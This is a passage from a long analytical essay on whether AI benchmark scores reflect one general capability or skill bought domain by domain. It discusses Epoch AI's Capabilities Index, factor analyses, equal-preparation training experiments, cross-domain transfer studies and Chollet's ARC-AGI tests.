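Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

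### What a single number misses

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores. The second gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis.

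Zhu tested more formally whether one number is enough. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and tasks on a computer's command line. Zhu used a structural test to look for a separate factor behind these four and found none by the rule fixed in advance.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, the plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but statistically significant. It was about as large for the other eight benchmarks, so it is not evidence of a separate ability for paid work. The plain average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data less well.

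The two tests can disagree because parallel analysis keeps only factors that stand out from random noise in a sample of 96, while a weaker pattern can still improve a prediction. Models seem to differ in more than one way, but an average score captures most of the difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI condenses the general dimension into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken the same set of tests, so a plain average would compare models that sat different exams. The index instead estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

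score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. For example, it turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −1 into 27%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1. Model A scores 50% on the older one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and we can set both to 0. Model B scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 2. B scores only 27% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model C never took the older benchmark, but it scores 50% on the newer one, so its capability is also 3. C is therefore three units above A, although they have no test in common. Epoch AI estimates the values for every model and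 benchmark at once, choosing those that best reproduce all the scores.

The equation assumes that each model has a single capability, so an ECI score can't by itself show that one exists. The equation's fit to the data is better evidence, and Epoch AI reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its benchmarks, but this is partly automatic because the index is made from those benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering as well.

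### Why a general factor need not be a general ability

Suppose a company releases two models a year and tests them in two domains. These scores are invented.

| Year | First model (domain 1, domain 2) | Second model (domain 1, domain 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 2 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |
| 3 | 90, 100 | 100, 90 |

Within each year, the model that does better in one domain does worse in the other (a correlation of −1). Across all six models, the correlation is about 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. These pooled figures are not strong evidence of a general ability, because both domains improve every year, and two separate teams, each working on one domain and sharing nothing, could have produced the same scores.

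Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates affects its correlations. One of its data sets includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, and its ranking may agree less with the others for that reason alone.

One way to check is to subtract the time trend. In the invented example, subtracting each year's average from the scores changes the pooled correlation from 0.95 to −1. But when Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from five real benchmarks, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Even among models from the same date, those that did better in one domain tended to do better in the others.

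Zhu found a similar drop in shared variance, from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range runs from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. Zhu also points out that release date reflects real improvements in data, algorithms and training. If general capability rises every year, subtracting the trend removes much of that rise along with any coincidental correlation.

#### Model size

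Model size is another common cause of correlated scores. In a study of whether benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to measure, Kearns found that larger models did better on most tasks, and that the dominant factor correlated with the number of parameters in a model. After he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concluded that this general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

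Kearns's figures support a weaker conclusion. Size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the factor, and an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. His statistical model, which includes size and an S-shaped relationship between capability and scores, replaced the dominant factor with three smaller ones that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of shared variance. But a version that kept the S-shaped relationship and left out size divided the variance almost identically, so the S-shaped relationship, rather than size, seems to have split the dominant factor. His model also predicted scores on hidden tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

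Even if model size explained the whole factor, that wouldn't favour the investment explanation, because a developer who trains a larger model on general text is not investing in one domain.

#### Spending on everything at once

A more serious difficulty is that spending on many domains at once could raise every score without any general capability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

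Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had focused on getting its models to program autonomously, and the models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra effort. Developers were also buying large amounts of specialised training material, which they might not need if every skill improved together. This evidence is weak too, because they could have reason to buy the material even if training on one task helped with many others.

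Even if scores rise together only because developers work on many domains at once, progress need not be slow. Developers could keep raising every popular score for as long as they had the money, data and compute. Correlations between popular benchmarks can't show what happens in domains that developers neglect, but researchers could compare models after giving them all the same preparation.

### Many small abilities

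Psychologists have argued about what g means for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a single cause inside the mind, which is only one possible explanation of that regularity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation in 1916, now called sampling theory, in which each test draws on many small, independent abilities and any two tests correlate because they share some of them.

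Suppose a mind has 1,000 such abilities and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then have about 250 abilities in common, half of those each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With twelve tests, the formula for the first component shows that it would explain 54% of the variance, which is typical of human scores. If each test used 800 of the abilities, the correlation would be about 0.8 and the first component would explain 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found for AI. A factor as strong as the one in the AI data can therefore arise even when no single ability governs performance.

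For a language model, the small abilities might include following instructions, doing arithmetic and keeping track of a long document. A developer who improved arithmetic to raise a finance score would also raise scores in physics and every other domain that uses arithmetic, but only in those domains. Under sampling theory, then, there is no single general ability, but it doesn't follow that each domain needs its own investment. This is closest to the mixed explanation.

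### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around 2023 and has since declined as models specialised. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
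| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models such as o1. Krakauer suggests that these models excelled at problems that need a deep search, while earlier models had mainly improved at recalling a broad range of knowledge.

Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The best models also scored close to full marks on some of these tests, which left little real variation for the tests to share. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of dividing them into periods, the first component's share of the variance on the same four tests stayed above 90%.

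Krakauer also subtracted the general component from scores on five benchmarks, the fifth being the science test GPQA. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were now negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces most of that average. His general component weighted the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a model with positive scores on some tests must have negative scores on others. If the remaining scores added up to exactly zero and varied equally on all five tests, the average correlation would be −0.25.

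Correlations varied widely between pairs of domains. Scores correlated positively for competition mathematics and GPQA (0.59) and for school mathematics and programming (0.53), but negatively for school mathematics and GPQA (−0.80). Hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may therefore be partly separate skills, although these correlations come from only 19 models. The correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA was also unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods.

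Zhu's data from July 2026 include harder tests and many models that can reason at length, and one dimension still dominates. The general factor has therefore persisted, though it may have weakened since 2023.

### Levels and growth rates

AI can be more capable in some domains than in others even when there is a strong general factor. If we subtracted 50 points from every model's mathematics score, the correlations would stay the same, but the models would be much further from the best human mathematicians.

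METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures performance by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best model has a horizon of eight hours in programming and five minutes in operating software through a screen, and that both double every four months. The two horizons are then perfectly correlated, but the one for operating software is about 26 months behind, because it must double about 6.6 times to reach eight hours.

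Milestones in two domains could therefore be years apart even if one general capability drove both, as in world B of the threshold model.

Scores that correlate strongly can also rise at different rates. In Krakauer's data, MMLU and MATH scores correlate strongly, but MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year and MATH scores by about 34. These rates are hard to compare, because ten points on one test may represent much more progress than ten points on the other.

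The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why a composite index doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. According to the essay, these are essentially the same trend on different scales, because the horizon is approximately 10 raised to a multiple of a model's total score on METR's tasks. Steady gains in score therefore become exponential gains in hours. If hours were the right unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

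The units of the ECI depend on an assumption too. A rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% as three, because Epoch AI chose an S-shaped curve and applied it to every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would rank the models in nearly the same order, but they could change the distances between them. The essay adds that developers' progress and test writers' choices influence each other, since people write benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. This shared influence could produce an apparent acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons, so seeing one in both isn't independent confirmation that AI progress sped up.

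The ranking of models on such scales is therefore much more reliable than any claim about how fast they are improving, including the claim that scores in two domains are rising at the same rate.

### The argument against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to the idea that minds can be ranked by intelligence at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A great many goals and environments are possible, and there is no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. A system might score 3.56 under one set of weights and get a very different score under another, equally reasonable set.

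Counting only the tasks that people care about would not be neutral either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and a dolphin might consider those serious failings. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because a high score may go with broader abilities in people but not in machines. Language models can already beat the average person on such tests, but that doesn't establish that they match people overall. By the same reasoning, a ridiculous mistake on one easy task doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence.

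Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. The best reply for somebody who uses an index is that the correlations are strong among current language models on current benchmarks, so most reasonable sets of weights should produce similar rankings. Zhu gives an example from a related index, where removing the benchmarks suspected of having leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. An index can therefore be a good summary of how today's models differ without being a theory of intelligence.

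This reply works for comparisons between language models, but not for comparisons between models and people. In the ECI equation, a test-taker with a higher capability number scores higher on every benchmark. Most people find the visual puzzles in the early ARC-AGI tests easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. The equation can't reproduce both results with one capability number for people and one for a model.

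People and models can also fail the same task for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a game that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. People had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had the full record in front of them, but several still failed to use it when the boxes appeared as an image. The researchers also tested models on picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a standard measure of reasoning in people. The models' scores on these puzzles barely correlated (0.09) with their average scores on ordinary AI benchmarks. A milestone on one human test is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on another, even if people's scores on the two tests rise together.

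Whether a general factor appears also depends on which systems are tested. Suppose a chess engine, a Go program and a protein-folding program were tested in all three domains, and each scored 100 in its own and zero in the others. Scores in any two domains would correlate at −0.5. Studies of the general factor leave out such narrow tools because a chess engine can't take a law exam. Their results describe language models and provide no evidence that general capability drove the milestones of Deep Blue's era.

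## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Unlike correlations, experiments can show whether scores rise together because of one underlying ability or because developers trained each skill separately, since the experimenter chooses what changes. If researchers train a model further on mathematics alone and its law scores rise, extra legal training can't explain the rise.

In the threshold model, a score is a_d × G + S_d, and outsiders normally see only the sum. Researchers can separate the two terms in two ways. Some give every model the same training for a task, so that S_d no longer differs between models, and see which gaps in scores remain. Others raise S_d in one domain and test the model in other domains. If scores there rise, part of the investment in the first domain raised G, and if they don't change, the investment was strictly domain-specific.

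Retraining a model requires access to its weights, so these experiments use open models or models the researchers built. The models are mostly small, and none is a leading system of 2026.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) coined the term "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge of a test while training a model. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training text, or pick the mixture of data that produces the best benchmark scores. These practices can raise scores without any test questions leaking, and the three researchers don't regard them as cheating.

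They collected 56 open base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the comparison is between models from before and after November of that year. It uses two tests, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. The equation behind it is

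A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to train it, and r is the accuracy from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same material for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. On both tests, the newer models' lead fell close to zero and was not statistically significant. Older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already trained on similar material.

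The researchers reproduced the effect by giving task training to copies of the older models and leaving the originals alone. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when the researchers then trained both groups on the task.

The newer models led on MMLU mainly because they had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Their lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored this way, and the newer models led on them only when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

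This is strong evidence for the investment explanation on these tests, but the results on harder tests are mixed. The same extra training removed the newer models' entire lead on the science test GPQA, but only 19% of it on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33% on the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice questions didn't fit. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions offered four. With MMLU Pro reduced to four options, the remaining gap shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. That supports their suspicion, but some of the remaining gap may be real progress.

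After equal training, models built with more compute still beat those built with less, and more regularly than before. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute accounted for 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. The investment explanation therefore accounts for newer models beating older ones built with the same compute. But compute used to train on general text isn't domain-specific, so general capability better explains why the larger runs beat the smaller ones.

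Practice also changed how much training compute models needed before an ability seemed to appear. The older models started to do better than guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations. After practice on the 64,000 examples, they started to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A sudden jump on a benchmark can therefore come at lower or higher compute depending on preparation, even if the main training run is the same.

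### Rankings after equal preparation

If developers prepare their models unevenly for benchmarks, different benchmarks should rank the models differently, and equal preparation should make the rankings agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and compared the copies' rankings with those of the original models.

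Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, it takes every pair of models and asks whether both benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests ranked the models rather differently before training (τ = 0.55), and much more similarly after it (0.84). The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and within the Qwen family from 74% to 93%.

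The disagreements between benchmarks therefore came largely from uneven preparation, as the investment explanation predicts. But the general factor got stronger when models were equally prepared, which counts against investment as the explanation of that factor. If Epoch AI's "contingent" world fully explained the general factor, equal preparation should have weakened it by removing the differences in what developers invested in.

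Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that, for base models, the task training did not impose the order. Before any task training, they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings about as closely (0.78) as the benchmarks agreed with each other.

There are better reasons for caution. The models run from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so size alone will determine much of their ranking. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six candidate benchmarks because of oddities during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the remaining sample favours tasks where practice works. And a few epochs of practice can't even out all the differences in what the models have already read. A model with medical text in its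 original training data would still have an advantage on a medical test.

Each of the 1,464 tested systems was also tuned for a single benchmark. The rankings show how well each model could do as a specialist, not whether tuning on one benchmark improves performance on another.

A newer method, from *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), replaces the training set with reinforcement learning at test time, which helps because many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, again came into much closer agreement. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already agreed, and continued to do so.

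### What targeted data is worth in compute

The threshold model treats G and S_d as if they came in the same units. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an approximate way to convert between them. It reports on more than 500 models trained from scratch, some on ordinary high-quality text and others on text chosen because it resembled the training questions of particular benchmarks. Choosing the text this way had the same effect as using 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute, or 0.8 to 1.5 doublings.

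The targeted models had weaker broader capabilities. But models trained towards a different and more varied set of 39 benchmarks remained competitive on the original ones, even though their training had not targeted them. Small models, trained with 10²⁰ operations, did best on the top 3% of the data pool, and the best share rose to 30% at 10²³ operations. If that trend continues, narrow targeting will become somewhat less useful as training runs grow, at least while the model is learning from general text.

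### Whether mathematics practice helps elsewhere

Mathematics is a popular subject for extra training because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using the same problems for both. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked solutions, and the imitation version learned to reproduce the ones that reached the right answer. The reinforcement version wrote its own solutions, and its only feedback was whether the final answer was correct.

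| Average score (%) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The published average for other reasoning after reinforcement is 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Both methods worked in mathematics, but they had opposite effects on two other abilities. After imitation, the model's score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, and its score for answering questions in a conversation fell from 10% to under 2%. After reinforcement, both scores rose. A model that reaches a mathematics milestone can therefore get better or worse at ordinary conversation, depending on how its developers trained it.

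Most of the average gain in other reasoning comes from one of the four tests, on planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement and to 68.6% after imitation. The average on the other three (science, coding and medical questions) rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement, but only to 37.5% with imitation. A gain of nearly ten points from mathematics practice alone is still evidence of a shared ability, or at least of shared habits.

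Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the relative gain elsewhere by the relative gain in mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide, because the index is easy to distort. A second imitation model, which copied answers written without long reasoning, got an index of +741.5 for other reasoning. It had learned little mathematics, which made the divisor small, and its planning score had started very low, which inflated the relative gain.

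They also examined more than 20 reasoning models released by others and found the same contrast between training by reinforcement and training by imitation. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence, though it covers only one model.

### Which domains need their own data

Training can also start from domains other than mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes Guru, a data set of reinforcement learning problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

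In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B, separately on each of four domains, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems per domain. They then tested each trained model in all four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
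| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model's mathematics score improved whichever domain it was trained on. Training on 5,000 logic puzzles, about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, raised the score almost as much as training on 5,000 mathematics problems. But the model became good at the knights and knaves puzzles only when it was trained on them, and the separate puzzle domain also needed its own training data.

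Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, and that practice of any kind made the model use what it had learned. The text contained far fewer logic puzzles, so practice had less to bring out. The later "transfer" to mathematics therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that logic puzzles teach mathematics.

The science results need even more caution. GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so a model that guessed every time would score about 25%. This model started at around 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics practice raised its score to 19.6% and logic practice raised it to 21.5%, both still below guessing. The model may only have learned to finish its answers in the right form. A model trained only to do that would be a useful control.

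The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When the model was trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8%. A general system can therefore lose one skill when its developers add another, which doesn't happen with separate narrow tools.

Mixing the domains avoided most of this damage in an experiment that compared one model trained on mathematics, science and logic together with separate models trained on a single subject each.

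| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| One model, mixed training | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| One model, science then mathematics then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

The mixed model performed slightly worse than the mathematics specialist and better than the other two specialists. This is some evidence in favour of general systems over specialised ones, although the model is tiny by current standards.

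### Why the same training helps one model and hurts another

Other experiments differ on whether training in one domain helps or hurts performance in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse, whereas Huan and colleagues saw coding improve by 11 points. Code training helped on most other tasks in a model already trained to follow instructions, but had different effects on the base version.

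Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the effect of mathematics training on other tasks depends largely on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which Huan and colleagues had prepared. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. Training by imitation, in which a model learns to copy solutions, lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics. Qwen still gained on some, perhaps because the solutions it copied came from another Qwen model.

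Their explanation is that practice mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose a model faces a mathematics problem and is equally likely to look for a formula or to check every case. The formula works, so training raises its probability to 90%. How far this carries over to a new problem depends on how similar the two problems look to the model, which Cheng and colleagues express as an overlap c:

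new probability ∝ old probability × (change on the training problem)^c

With an overlap of 0.5 and equal preferences at the start, the factors are √(90 ÷ 50) for the formula and √(10 ÷ 50) for checking cases. The model now tries the formula 75% of the time on the new problem. If it always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 50% to 75% when the problem needs the formula. When the problem needs case-checking, the same practice lowers the success rate from 50% to 25%. A model that started with different preferences would get different results.

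Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after training, and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers, but 16 samples are too few to show that the original model couldn't have produced it.

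A further test gives a model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. Usually, and particularly in mathematics, training improved the score on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. One exception was BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, where training raised Qwen's single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

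So a model may score much higher on a benchmark while the range of problems it can solve, given enough attempts, stays the same or shrinks. The gain is still useful, because people have fewer wrong answers to read through. But it differs from a rise in G, which should widen that range in domains the model wasn't trained on.

The transfer experiments fit the mixed explanation best. Practice in one domain improves performance in others, which a pure investment explanation doesn't allow. How much it helps depends on what the model has already read and how it already solves problems. The large gains in logic and puzzles came only from practice in those domains.

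### Chess records in the training data

An unexpected skill in a general system may come from specific training data rather than general capability. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess far better than the chat models that came after it. OpenAI's training data turned out to include a filtered collection of chess games, though the model's chess had at first seemed to be a general skill that emerged from predicting text.

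OpenAI's use of such records in training is documented, but the idea that they explain this particular model's play is a reasonable inference. The Llama-style chess model showed that a network of this kind can play very strongly after training on the game.

The inference doesn't yet explain why the chat models are weaker. They may have seen fewer games, or lost the skill when OpenAI trained them for conversation, much as Huan's imitation model lost its ability to follow instructions. Only OpenAI could settle this, by training the same model again without the games.

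### Buying skill one domain at a time

In a letter to readers titled *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues that much of today's progress comes from deliberate work on particular skills. He writes that the first language models became broad because the public web covers so many topics, and that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. A lab that wants its model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance may now have to find or generate a large amount of text on the subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it.

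Teaching a model to do things takes even more work. To teach it to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng contrasts this with people, who can handle a much wider range of tasks after far less reading and computer practice.

Ng doesn't estimate the cost of any of this, but Guru gives an idea of the work behind even a modest data set. One of its sources had 227,000 problems in which a model must predict what a piece of code will do. Filtering reduced them to 12,100, and then to 3,700.

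Each domain also needs a way to mark answers. Guru used a small language model to mark science answers. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), which builds on Guru, drops that model because its mistakes would add noise to the training, and uses only answers that a program can mark. Skills that a program can't check are harder to train, which may partly explain why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and coding.

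Ng's letter is one expert's account rather than a measurement. He expects the piecemeal work and limited generalisation to drive rapid progress together. His description fits the experiments fairly well, since knights and knaves needed its own training data and mathematics did not.

By contrast, Anthropic stated in April 2026 that the cyber-security skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview had come from general improvement, without training aimed at that skill. If so, the general-capability explanation predicts this kind of gain, while the investment explanation can't easily account for it.

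Even if the statement is true, it doesn't rule out heavy training in a related domain. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on reading code, and developers work intensively on their models' coding skills. A model could become dangerous in cyber security without a single security exercise because its developers had trained it on thousands of programming exercises. The gain would then reflect transfer between neighbouring domains, which is narrower than a general rise in ability.

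Outsiders can't check any of this. They would need to see what Mythos Preview was trained on and, ideally, compare the model with a copy trained without the coding exercises, and only Anthropic can make that copy.

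## Tests on tasks that no one prepared the system for

People who can't inspect a model's training data can still test the model on held-out tasks, which its developers didn't prepare it for through training or any other means. In the threshold model, domain-specific investment, S_d, is close to zero for a held-out task, so the score depends mostly on general capability. Such tasks are hard to find, and they rarely stay held out once developers know people will judge their models by them.

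### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the best-known argument for testing systems on tasks that no one prepared them for. Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by finding the closest match. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

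OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a chosen range of tasks. For each task, his formula comes down to

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

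Chollet weights the result for each task by how much people value the task, then averages the results. He measures the other quantities by program length, starting from the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system already contains before it starts learning. Experience is the useful new information the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that somebody would still have to write if they already had the starting system and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly.

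Suppose three systems become equally good at a new game, each with a skill of 1. For two of them, the difficulty is 0.6 and prior knowledge is 0.1. The faster learner needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The slower one needs 1.1, because it needs some of the same information several times, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. The third system's developers wrote the whole solution into it. That leaves nothing to generalise, so its difficulty and score are both 0, although it plays as well as the others.

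Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to designing tests and says that others may be equally valid. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The argument about bought skill depends only on the weaker claim that skill at a task developers prepared for is weak evidence of skill at tasks they didn't prepare for.

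### What a solver has to do

Chollet's paper introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to let objects fall as if under gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, so that schooling gives people no advantage.

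ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but requires longer reasoning, because solvers must apply several rules in sequence or interpret symbols. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the puzzles with games. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out and then use this knowledge in later, harder levels. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

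The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring novelty by program length.

A level's score depends on how many actions the solver needs:

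level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1% on that level. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap stops one unusually efficient level from distorting the average.

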